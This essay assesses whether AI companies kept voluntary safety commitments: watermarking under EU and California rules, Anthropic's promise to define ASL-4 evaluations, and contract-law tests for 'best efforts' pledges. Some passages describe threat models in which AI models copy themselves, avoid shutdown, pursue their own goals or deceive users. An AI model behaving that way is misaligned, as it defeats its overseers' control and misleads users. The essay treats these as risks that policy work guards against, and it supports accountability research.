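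On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark after all, citing European law in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The tool, called textGrain, would reach ChatGPT users only in the European Union, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Developers elsewhere can switch it on, but the detector is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

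OpenAI's test results support some of its earlier caution. With the false-positive rate set at 1 percent, the detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95 percent of 400-token passages. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 percent.

### The dates the law supplied

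Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. That extension has now ended (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

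The law set a date but left the standard of success partly open. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026), marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable where that is technically feasible. Desmarais notes in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that no clear legal benchmark exists for how well a watermark must work, so nobody can be sure that textGrain complies.

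A code of practice partly fills the gap. Its signatories must use at least two layers of marking for images, audio and video (the 2023 promise accepted one) and must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show that its own measures satisfy Article 50, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

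California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the original promise. It covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool and include visible and machine-readable disclosures, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a later bill, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, the amended act also requires large online platforms to detect provenance data, which should help with the problem of marks going unread after an upload.

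These laws may also have ended the White House promise, which the companies meant to last only until similar regulations came into force. Even if the promise ended on 2 August 2026, a new law would not excuse a company that was already late, so the period to judge is the roughly three years from July 2023.

### Verdicts on Google and OpenAI

The two laws also suggest how long the work should take. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave companies two years before the marking duty applied. California's governor signed its act in September 2024, about 15 months before the original start date. Lawmakers set those periods for a whole industry, when the technology was further along than in 2023. Still, Google had a working image watermark within six weeks of the promise. Two years from the promise, to July 2025, seems generous for a company with Google's or OpenAI's resources.

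Google kept the promise. By May 2025 it was marking images, video and audio on a large scale, with a method that withstands ordinary editing. It did less well at helping people check for the marks. It launched a detection portal within the two years but favoured journalists and researchers on the waitlist, although the promise was to help "users". Ordinary users could check content only later, through the Gemini app. This short delay in one part of the work is hardly enough to call a breach.

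OpenAI kept the promise for marking images but was late with the rest. It began marking images in 2024, though with metadata that a screenshot removes. It didn't release its own image checker to the public until May 2026, or extend its audio marking until the end of July, two days before the California and EU rules began to apply. Both came about a year after a reasonable time had passed.

Wang and colleagues judged OpenAI more favorably, giving it full marks on this promise for its work up to the end of 2024, but they were looking for public evidence of each step, and a limited release could count. OpenAI could also argue that much of its audio fell under the exception for an assistant's default voices. That argument works for ChatGPT speaking to its own user, but less well for audio that other companies generate through OpenAI's service and put in their own products, where listeners may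 not know whose voice they are hearing.

OpenAI was probably in breach on audio and public checking from mid-2025, and it repaired most of the breach a year later. This is uncertain because outsiders don't know what caused the delay. If, for example, OpenAI asked Google for SynthID in 2024 and Google refused, the case for calling OpenAI late would be much weaker.

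## Worked example: the promise to define the next safety level in time

The promise to mark AI-made content had no due date, so judging it meant estimating how long the work should take. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) before it trained any model that reached the third. That deadline removes the need for such an estimate, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic kept the promise, largely because it never said what a finished definition had to contain.

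### The general wording and the detailed wording

This policy dealt only with catastrophes, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time, including Anthropic's Claude 2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of, for example, a biological attack, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

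Anthropic thought that any definition of the higher levels written in 2023 would soon be out of date. It therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed, in general terms, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

Further on, it promised more specifically to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", and a summary table listed the same commitment for both capabilities and evaluations. The part on ASL-3 security promised "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols". A warning-sign evaluation is a test designed to give a positive result shortly before a model becomes dangerous, while there is still time to stop.

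None of the detailed passages mentions the safeguards an ASL-4 model would need. But Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures. If that definition applies to the general wording, the company also promised to specify the ASL-4 safeguards.

This broader reading has good support. Anthropic also used "define" for ASL-3, and its account of ASL-3 covered capabilities, security and rules for deployment. It wrote that it was too early to define ASL-4 "capabilities, containment measures, or deployment measures", which suggests that a full definition would include all three.

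The case for the narrower reading is slightly better. In three places, Anthropic described what was due before ASL-3 training, and each time it left out safeguards. Under a separate rule, if a model came close to the next level, training would stop until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. That rule allows for the level to still be undefined when a model approaches it. Courts usually give specific terms more weight than general ones, and it is fair to do the same here. On the narrower reading, Anthropic owed a description of the dangerous capabilities and the tests for detecting them.

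### How the event worked as a deadline

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold during training, and also every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power the model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic aimed for the tests to come out positive while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level, so that a fourfold step would not carry the model past it. Anthropic was to define ASL-4 when an ASL-3 test first came out positive, before continuing training.

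This deadline depended on the risk. If AI progress had stalled for ten years, Anthropic would not have had to define the next level during that time, and if a model had crossed the tests' threshold within six months, the definition would have been due by then. If the work took longer than expected, the company could pause training, and it had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

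The weakness was that outsiders depended on Anthropic to announce the event. They at least knew the test for autonomy. Anthropic published five sample tasks, each taking a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the test was positive if the model passed half of the tasks. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still developing its evaluations and gave no pass mark.

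A company can also change which event makes a promise due. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the autonomy test into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. The change may have been scientifically justified, but it also meant that a model could pass the original test without making the ASL-4 definition due.

Anthropic also had a financial reason to avoid declaring the event. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic later acknowledged its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. A fixed date creates no such incentive, because nobody can delay it by interpreting a test result differently.

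### How the promise shrank before it was due

Anthropic changed the promise twice before it released an ASL-3 model. The first change came in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October. The policy now used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards and introduced "Capability Thresholds", levels of ability that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

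For ASL-4, Anthropic now promised to add the thresholds to its policy and to check any ASL-3 model against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment, and the company no longer promised to define the tests beforehand. The later deadline matters because a model can do harm before its release, for example if someone steals it. The list of notable changes at the back of the document mentioned the new approach to testing but not the new deadline.

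The second change, on 31 March 2025, was version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which finally set out thresholds beyond those for ASL-3. One of them, CBRN-4, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to perform roughly as well as a world-class, state-backed team.

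Anthropic ended the original promise in the changelog of the same document, writing, "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". It said that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

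The explanation is a good reason to stop grouping thresholds into levels, but it does not justify dropping the tests. Anthropic could have promised to publish a test for each threshold before training a model that might come near it, without using levels.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 52 days after version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect. By then the policy had reached version 2.2. Claude Opus 4 was the company's first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic applied them because its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

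The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had promised not to release an ASL-3 model until it had worked out what ASL-4 meant, and had now released one without publicly defining ASL-4. His paraphrase was slightly generous to the company, because the 2023 deadline was the training of such a model, which comes before its release.

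The 2023 deadline depended on a positive warning test, which was meant to come before any confirmation that the model needed the safeguards. Anthropic therefore had only a weak argument that the event had not happened, even though it called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional" and had not confirmed that the model needed them. Its own rule since October 2024 had also been to treat a model as having passed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise.

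A spokesperson instead told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. When Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could change it, the spokesperson answered that Anthropic could not do so at will, since the board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had set up the Trust to hold itself accountable, but Lovely noted that the Trust seemed behind schedule in appointing directors to that board.

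This is Anthropic's best defence, because it had said from the start that it would amend the policy and would record each change in the document before putting it into effect. It recorded the removal of this promise seven weeks before the release. Lovely's word "quietly" is only partly fair, because although the main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the removal, a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it, as he added after publication.

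A right to amend still has limits. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as "adding a new ASL level or slightly modifying the set of evaluations". Filling in ASL-4 fits that description, but removing the duty to define the ASL-4 tests, shortly before releasing a model that would have made them due, was a different kind of change. One of Anthropic's researchers had also treated the duty as firm in 2023, when he or she defended the policy against sceptics by citing a commitment to develop, by the time a model reached ASL-3, the conditions that would halt further scaling. The company can't fairly use the promise to answer critics and later treat it as provisional.

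After Lovely's article appeared, Anthropic also replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. In an online discussion, an employee named the thresholds as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and added that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release and published the results.

The employee was right about CBRN-4 but wrong about AI R&D-4. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Under version 2.1, this threshold required only ASL-3 security, plus a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. AI R&D-5, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was the threshold that required at least ASL-4 security. The error does not affect the substance of the reply, since a model that falls short of AI R&D-4 presumably falls short of AI R&D-5 as well.

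Lovely answered that Anthropic had promised warning-sign evaluations as well as thresholds, and that its policy contained no such evaluations for ASL-4. He also pointed out that the company had left the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update".

| Part of the definition | Did Anthropic promise it in 2023? | Position on 22 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | In the policy since 31 March |
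| Warning-sign evaluations | Yes, in all three detailed passages | Not in the policy, though Anthropic had tested the model |
| Safeguards | Only on the broader reading | Mostly left to a future update |

Lovely's point about the safeguards is weaker, because it depends on the general wording and a footnote. His point about the evaluations is correct. Anthropic had promised to define the tests before training, and outsiders had no way to know whether it had. The timing matters because a company that chooses its tests and pass marks when it already has a model to release can choose, even without meaning to, ones that the model will pass. Anthropic could argue that it must have had such tests, since it used them on Claude Opus 4, and that it had reason to keep the details of tests for biological weapons private. But neither argument shows that it defined the tests before training.

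On balance, Anthropic broke the part of its promise that concerned the tests. It may have kept the part about capabilities, depending on whether the first positive ASL-3 test came before or after 31 March 2025, which only the company knows. The breach was limited, since Anthropic gave notice and checked the model against a higher threshold. If the right to amend covered any change, there was no breach, only a change of policy, but on that reading Anthropic could never have broken the promise as long as it edited the document first.

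### The missing test of "defined"

Critics had found the underlying problem soon after Anthropic published the policy. One objected that the company could keep its promise to define ASL-4 with a short post. The post might say that ASL-4 systems are those that can copy themselves in the wild, match people at most mental tasks or greatly speed up AI research, and that Anthropic would handle them with better security and an improved version of its current training method. The critic wanted something more like a named test with a required score.

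A defender of the policy agreed that the ASL-4 part was an IOU, but thought this was sensible because nobody could see far enough ahead to write the definition. They also predicted that people would argue over whether Anthropic had got it right. That defence explains why Anthropic left the content of ASL-4 open in 2023, but the company could still have said what form the definition would take. For example, it could have promised that the definition would name at least one test and a pass mark for each danger, without knowing which tests or marks it would choose.

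The objection was even stronger than the critic suggested, because Anthropic had already written something close to that short post. In a section of early thoughts, it guessed that an ASL-4 model might become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world, or greatly boost a malicious AI programme. Anthropic labelled the passage a guess, so it could not have called it a definition in September 2023. But if it had republished the same sentences in 2025 without that label, the promise would not have clearly ruled them out as a definition.

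The obvious standard for a definition of ASL-4 is Anthropic's own definition of ASL-3, since it used the same word for both. That definition was more precise for autonomy than for biological weapons. For autonomy, it had tasks, a pass mark and a budget of about $1,000 for each attempt. For biological weapons, it referred only to a "substantially" increased risk and left the tests for later. The CBRN-4 threshold of 2025 is at least as precise as the biological part, so a defender could say that Anthropic had defined ASL-4 as well as it had ever defined that part of ASL-3, but a critic who compares the threshold with the autonomy test will find it much less precise.

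A fair standard is that a company has defined a safety level if a competent outsider could use the definition and a model's test results to tell whether the model has reached it. CBRN-4 doesn't meet this standard, because two experts could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model's help was substantial. The autonomy test for ASL-3 would have met it, even though Anthropic expected to replace the sample tasks.

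The gap also affected later promises. Anthropic had promised to define the ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models, and so on for each higher level. Without a clear test for ASL-4, outsiders could not have known when the ASL-5 definition was due.

### What became of ASL-4 in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the ASL-4 deployment and security standards. Williams and Freund note that these standards "were never clearly defined". Readers who had waited since March 2025 for the promised update on what the standards involved did not get it.

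Some of the content survived in other forms. Williams and Freund explain that the old ASL-4 security standard, which would protect a model's weights from theft by states, is now a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet it alone. The AI R&D-5 threshold also remains under a different name, but the company's own commitment when a model reaches it is to pursue the relevant goals in a new roadmap. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its existing ASL-3 protections.

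Anthropic said it stopped specifying safeguards for more advanced levels because doing so is "overly rigid". It also argued that it would fall behind less careful developers if it adopted strict measures and they did not. Both arguments are about safeguards, which are expensive to build and hard to plan years ahead. Neither explains why the evaluations are missing, since the company had promised to define those only one level ahead so that it would not have to commit too early.

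Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably, concluding that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. Several critics agreed that an open withdrawal was better than a silent one, but said that Anthropic had still gone back on its word and that people who had trusted the earlier commitments should now put less weight on the new ones. These positions are compatible, because when a company withdraws a promise openly, people know what to expect from then on, but this does not change whether the company had met the promise when it fell due.

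Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed on 2 April 2026 with the same main sections, including an appendix of notes on ASLs.

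## Deciding how much effort a promise to try demands

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, which was a task it could finish. But a company that promises to prioritise safety research owes only effort, and its critics have to work out how much effort was enough. Businesses often make such promises to one another when one side's income depends on how hard the other works. American contracts usually call for "best efforts" or "commercially reasonable efforts", and English ones for "best endeavours". A company that agrees to any of these terms doesn't guarantee a result, so judges need a way to tell whether it tried and failed or hardly tried.

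### A brewer that put profit first

Ballantine, a brewery that sold cheap beer in the northeastern United States, had lost money since 1965. In 1972 another brewer, Falstaff, bought the brand for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on each barrel of Ballantine it sold over the next six years. Falstaff also promised to "use its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales".

For three years Falstaff spent $1 million a year on advertising Ballantine and delivered to small accounts with its own trucks. Sales fell anyway, and Falstaff claimed to have lost $22 million on the brand by June 1975. Falstaff was struggling to pay its staff in the spring of 1975, when Paul Kalmanovitz, a businessman with 40 years in brewing, put in money and took control.

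Kalmanovitz cut Ballantine's advertising to $115,000 a year. He closed four of Falstaff's six retail depots, including one that supplied small shops and bars around New York, and the distributors who took over served far fewer of those customers. Falstaff also stopped setting goals for its salesmen and passed up an offer from Guinness-Harp to distribute Ballantine in New York City. Compared with 1974, Ballantine's sales were down 30 percent in 1975 and 46 percent in 1976, while sales by all brewers outside the top fifteen were up 2 percent in 1975 and down 13 percent in 1976. Falstaff itself recovered, earning $8.7 million in 1976.

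James Bloor, the trustee for Ballantine's former owner, sued and won. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the verdict because Falstaff, once it was out of financial danger, had not even explored whether it could slow the fall in sales without substantial losses. The court did not rely on the fall alone, since much of it happened because the big national brewers were taking customers from all the small ones. The judges also agreed that Falstaff did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy.

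Falstaff could freely sacrifice sales for profit with its own brands, but it had given up some of that freedom over Ballantine because the royalty was part of the purchase price. It had to treat Ballantine at least as well as its own beers, and even that might not be enough. It could not pursue what the court called "profit uber alles" (profit above everything) without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales.

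Bloor only had to show that Falstaff "simply didn't care about Ballantine's volume", without saying exactly what Falstaff should have done. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, since a company knows far more than its critics about what it could have afforded.

### The company's own habits and its peers' habits

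Several recent cases in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, involve more detailed clauses. The cases come from takeovers in which the buyer pays part of the price later, in sums called earnouts, if a product reaches agreed milestones. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represented the sellers in one of the cases, an inward-facing clause measures the buyer's effort against its usual practice with its own products, while an outward-facing clause measures it against what similar companies would do.

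Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to an inward-facing clause in 2019 when it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, eight of them clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). J&J had to put the same effort into winning those clearances as it usually put into "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), both sides understood that J&J had only one such product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys. J&J had given the Velys teams aggressive timelines and cash incentives for quick clearance.

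J&J treated Auris's robot, iPlatform, very differently. Within days of the purchase, it set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb, a surgical robot it was already developing. More than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to get an early prototype ready for seven difficult operations. iPlatform won, but the contest delayed its development. J&J then merged the two projects, although its own forecast showed that combining them would take an extra year. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the valuation improved after considering the effect on the milestone payments. The contract forbade J&J to take the cost of those payments into account.

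J&J could weigh ten factors, including expected profit, in deciding how hard to work. But the judges held that the term "priority" barred it from demoting the robots whenever profit or competition gave it a reason to.

In September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, awarded the sellers more than $1 billion. It found fraud because J&J's chief executive had described a milestone for another robot as nearly certain when he had reason to know it was not. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court upheld the fraud finding and most of the ruling on effort, but reversed the decision on the first milestone, which accounted for about $300 million of the award (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*). The contract tied that payment to a simpler kind of FDA clearance, which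 had become unavailable for the robot's first use, and the judges would not add an unwritten duty to seek a harder kind. The final judgment, entered on 26 January, was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' lawyers.

When Alexion Pharmaceuticals bought Syntimmune, a drug developer, in 2018, it agreed to an outward-facing clause, which required it to make the efforts that a similarly situated company would make for seven years. The price was $400 million upfront and $800 million spread over eight milestones, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery. When the sellers complained about Alexion's efforts in the first two years, Alexion replied that it still had five left. The court held that the efforts had to be persistent, according to a post on the DealLawyers.com Blog, *Earnouts* (2021). An AI company whose pledge has no deadline could argue every year that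 it still has time, but its efforts should have to be persistent too.

Alexion later ended development of the drug, and in September 2024 the court found that doing so had broken its promise, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds Pharma Buyer Failed to Use Commercially Reasonable* reports. The court also found that Alexion owed $130 million for a milestone the drug had already reached. In June 2025 it awarded more than $180 million for the lack of effort. According to Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach of Commercially Reasonable* (2025), the judge compared Alexion with a hypothetical biotechnology company in the same position, and under that comparison Alexion could not give the drug lower priority.

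*Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026) had no final judgment as of 3 August 2026, so an appeal could still change the result. The judge had awarded Alexion about $12 million because Syntimmune had broken a promise about manufacturing standards, but she was still deciding how to calculate interest.

Cephalon won under the same kind of standard. It bought Ception Therapeutics in 2010 and agreed to pay up to $400 million in earnouts (Cadwalader, *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies "Commercially Reasonable Efforts" in Earn-Out Provisions*). Fox Rothschild's *Court of Chancery Analyzes Commercially Reasonable Efforts in Earnout Dispute* reports that the payments depended on approvals of an antibody for two conditions, and that the sellers complained that work on one of them had stopped. The clause referred to the efforts of a company with substantially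 the same resources and expertise. In April 2024 the judge asked whether a reasonable company in the same circumstances would have continued, and found no breach (Gibson Dunn, 2024). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025).

*Earnouts* (2024), from the same blog, notes that Alexion and Cephalon both kept discretion over business decisions, limited by their promises of effort. Both ended a project, but Alexion lost its case and Cephalon won. Stopping work is therefore not in itself a breach of an outward-facing clause, because a sensible company might have stopped too.

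### Promises too vague to judge

Some judges refuse to enforce a promise of best efforts if the contract doesn't say how to measure them. In the 1970s Pinnacle published *The Executioner*, a profitable series of adventure novels by Don Pendleton. Pendleton could take the series to another publisher only if he and Pinnacle failed to agree on a new contract "after extending their best efforts". They negotiated for more than a year before he signed with Harlequin, and Pinnacle sued Harlequin for luring him away.

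In *Pinnacle Books, Inc. v. Harlequin Enterprises Ltd* (1981), Judge Kevin Duffy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that the clause was too vague to enforce. He accepted *Bloor* because a judge can look at a distributor's abilities and its record with similar products. But in a negotiation nobody has to make or accept any particular offer, so he could not say whether either side's offers were its best. The parties could have avoided this problem by agreeing, for example, that Pendleton would not talk to other publishers for a fixed period.

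New York courts still disagree about whether a contract has to state criteria for judging best efforts, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial division update enforcement of best efforts clauses*.

English courts are more willing to enforce these promises. In 2005 Blackpool Airport signed a 15-year agreement with Jet2 to use best endeavours to promote the airline's low-cost services. Fenwick Elliott's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2012) recounts that Jet2 ran some flights outside the airport's normal hours for four years before the two disagreed over whether the airport had to stay open for them. The agreement did not specify opening hours, and the airport argued that it could refuse flights that lost it money.

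The Court of Appeal ruled against the airport in 2012 by two judges to one. Early and late flights were essential to the airline's business model, so the airport had to accept them even at a loss, according to HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012). Lord Justice Moore-Bick, quoted in Macfarlanes' *Using your best endeavours*, said that a promise to use best endeavours can bind a company even if it is "difficult to determine in any given case" whether the company has broken it. Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours* explains that the court would refuse to enforce such a promise only if its object was too vague or the parties had given no criteria for assessing the effort.

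The duty still had limits. The trial judge would not declare that the airport had to accept these flights for the rest of the 15 years, as Mondaq's *Best endeavours to act against one's own commercial interests* reports. How far a company may protect its own finances depends on the contract, according to Mondaq's *What is meant by an obligation to use best endeavours*.

The White House promise to prioritise research on societal risks is closer to *Bloor* than to *Pinnacle*. "Societal risks" is broad, but a company does its own research and has other projects to compare that work with. The Paris call's language about exploring a cooperation mechanism is closer to *Pinnacle*. Even if the signers had firmly promised to explore one, progress would depend on talks with governments and competitors, and outsiders could not say which offer a company should have made. They could still object if a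 company never joined the talks.

### Questions for a safety-research pledge

**Did the company treat the work as it treats its other priorities?** This question suits a promise to "prioritize" something, since the word compares the work with the company's other activities. A critic should look for the equivalent of Velys, a project that the company openly treats as a priority. The two budgets need not match, because launching a product can cost far more than studying bias. It is more useful to check whether the safety team also has deadlines, bonuses and reserved computing time, and which team loses staff when another project falls behind. One weakness of this test is that a company that neglects all its projects equally would pass.

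The best evidence of whether a company tried hard enough is what competitors of similar size did after making the same promise. But the Delaware judges asked what a reasonable company would do, and the average competitor is not always reasonable. If every company neglected the research, comparing them only with one another would excuse them all. Also, a drug's expected sales justify spending on it, whereas a company interested only in profit might do no research on societal risks. The company should therefore be compared with a similar one that meant to keep its promise.

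Cost alone is a poor excuse for stopping work, as the Blackpool Airport case shows. In an earlier New York case discussed in *Bloor*, a bakery had stopped making bread crumbs under contract because production was "very uneconomical". The court said that lower profits than expected would not justify stopping, but a real threat to the whole business would. Otherwise, the bakery could stop only if its losses would be more than trivial. An AI company that cuts safety research should be able to show what else it considered cutting. Its defence is stronger, and closer to Cephalon's, if a sensible competitor would also have judged the research not worth continuing.

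### Applying the questions to an invented company

Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI company with 1,000 technical staff, promises to "prioritise research on whether models deceive their users". The company also calls its coding assistant a priority. Three competitors of about the same size have made the same research promise. In the second year a data centre opens late, and Larkfield's total computing budget falls from $500 million to $400 million.

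| | Larkfield's deception research | Larkfield's coding assistant | Competitors' deception research, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, year 1 | 60 | 150 | 30 |
| Computing budget, year 1 | $20 million | $75 million | $10 million |
| Staff, year 2 | 40 | 150 | 30 |
| Computing budget, year 2 | $10 million | $75 million | $10 million |

Larkfield passes the test that compares it with its competitors. Even after the cuts, it has a third more people working on the research than its average competitor, and an equal computing budget. Unless all four companies are neglecting the work, a critic would struggle to show that a similar company would have done more.

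Larkfield fails the inward-facing test. Its total computing budget fell by 20 percent, but it cut the research budget by half and left the coding assistant's budget intact. A proportionate cut would have left the research with $16 million. Larkfield could have found the additional $6 million by cutting the coding assistant's budget by 8 percent, and nothing suggests that this would have endangered the company.

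The wording of the pledge should decide which test applies. Larkfield promised to prioritise the research, so the inward-facing test applies, and it has probably broken its promise unless it can explain the cut, for example by showing that the researchers finished their most expensive experiments in the first year. If it had promised only to do as much as a responsible company of its size, it would have kept its word. A promise to "invest in" the research specifies neither comparison, so it would be hard to justify calling the cut a breach while Larkfield is still doing at least as much as its peers.

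Different figures would reverse the results. If Larkfield had also halved the coding assistant's budget and staff, and each competitor had 120 people and $40 million of computing for deception research, Larkfield would pass the inward-facing test and probably fail the outward-facing one.

### Where the comparison with contracts fails

The sellers in these cases had bargained for effort. Auris accepted the earnouts only because J&J committed to work hard on Auris's robots, and J&J got the company in return. When the judges expected J&J to accept some inconvenience or lost profit, they were holding it to part of that bargain. Nobody sold an AI company anything in exchange for its research pledge. It is fair to expect the company to do what it said, but harder to insist that it accept large losses unless it pledged to do so.

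The sellers also had access to internal records. J&J moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, which could have looked like a big increase in effort to outsiders. The sellers could show otherwise because they had J&J's forecast of a year's delay and its chief financial officer's remark about the milestone payments. Larkfield's critics would have no right to see the second-year figures in the table, and might know only that Larkfield had once announced a team of 60.

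They can still borrow part of the rule in *Bloor*. If public evidence shows that Larkfield cut the research more deeply than its other priorities, they can fairly ask it to explain why, without first proving which budget it should have cut instead.

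## Measuring the effort a company has made

Critics of a real company rarely see figures like Larkfield's, so they must estimate effort from whatever the company chooses to publish. They can use input measures, such as the money, staff or computing power it spent, or output measures, such as the papers and tools it produced. Input measures suit an effort pledge better, but companies publish far more about their outputs.

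### What outsiders can count

Spending shows what a company gave up to do the research, but the reported figure is easy to inflate because the company decides what counts as safety work. If Larkfield relabelled another $150 million of content filtering and product testing as safety work, the safety share of its first-year computing budget would rise from 4 to 34 percent without any new experiments.

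Companies give few figures of this kind. In January 2025, Amazon told an institute reviewing its promises that the company continued "to invest in AI safety and security" but gave no amount (Schrantz, 2025). Google gave the institute a figure of $10 million, but this was the starting size of a fund for independent researchers that it had set up with other AI companies and philanthropists. The figure doesn't show how much Google contributed to the fund or what it spends on its own researchers.

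The share of computing power a company gives to safety research is a better measure of its effort when the work involves large experiments, since every team at an AI company wants more computing power. It is a poor measure when the work is done mostly by people, such as interviewing job applicants whom a biased hiring tool rejected. A company can also inflate this share by counting the routine safety training that every product goes through before release.

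Outsiders can sometimes estimate staff numbers from job advertisements, professional profiles and the author lists of papers. But moderators who remove abusive posts and scientists who study deception may both have "safety" in their job titles. A team can also keep all its people but lose the computing time they need for their work.

One way to measure a company's effort is to count its safety papers, which have dates and which other researchers can check. But the count omits work that the company keeps secret, and it rises when researchers split one result into several publications. It also depends on what counts as safety. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their 2023 White House promises, credited Apple with safety research, citing a paper on making models less toxic. They gave Adobe no credit for a survey of bias and fairness because they didn't regard fairness research as safety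 research.

Counts for the whole field have the same problem. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications deal with safety. A definition that included fairness and privacy would give a higher figure. Neither figure would measure how much any one company had done.

Released tools are at least easy to verify, because anyone can download them. Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia credit for an open-source toolkit for building safer chatbots, and Scale AI credit for a test of whether models know things that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. But it is hard to tell from a released tool how much work went into it or whether the work continued. Some tools also help to sell a company's other products, so the company might have built them without any pledge.

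Finally, a company can report its own activities. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it earned no credit for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the promise required.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to score companies on the White House promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signers. A company scored one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met.

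The researchers used only what the companies had released by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search engine, and then two of them separately scored each company on every indicator. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the scorers often read the same promise or document differently. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

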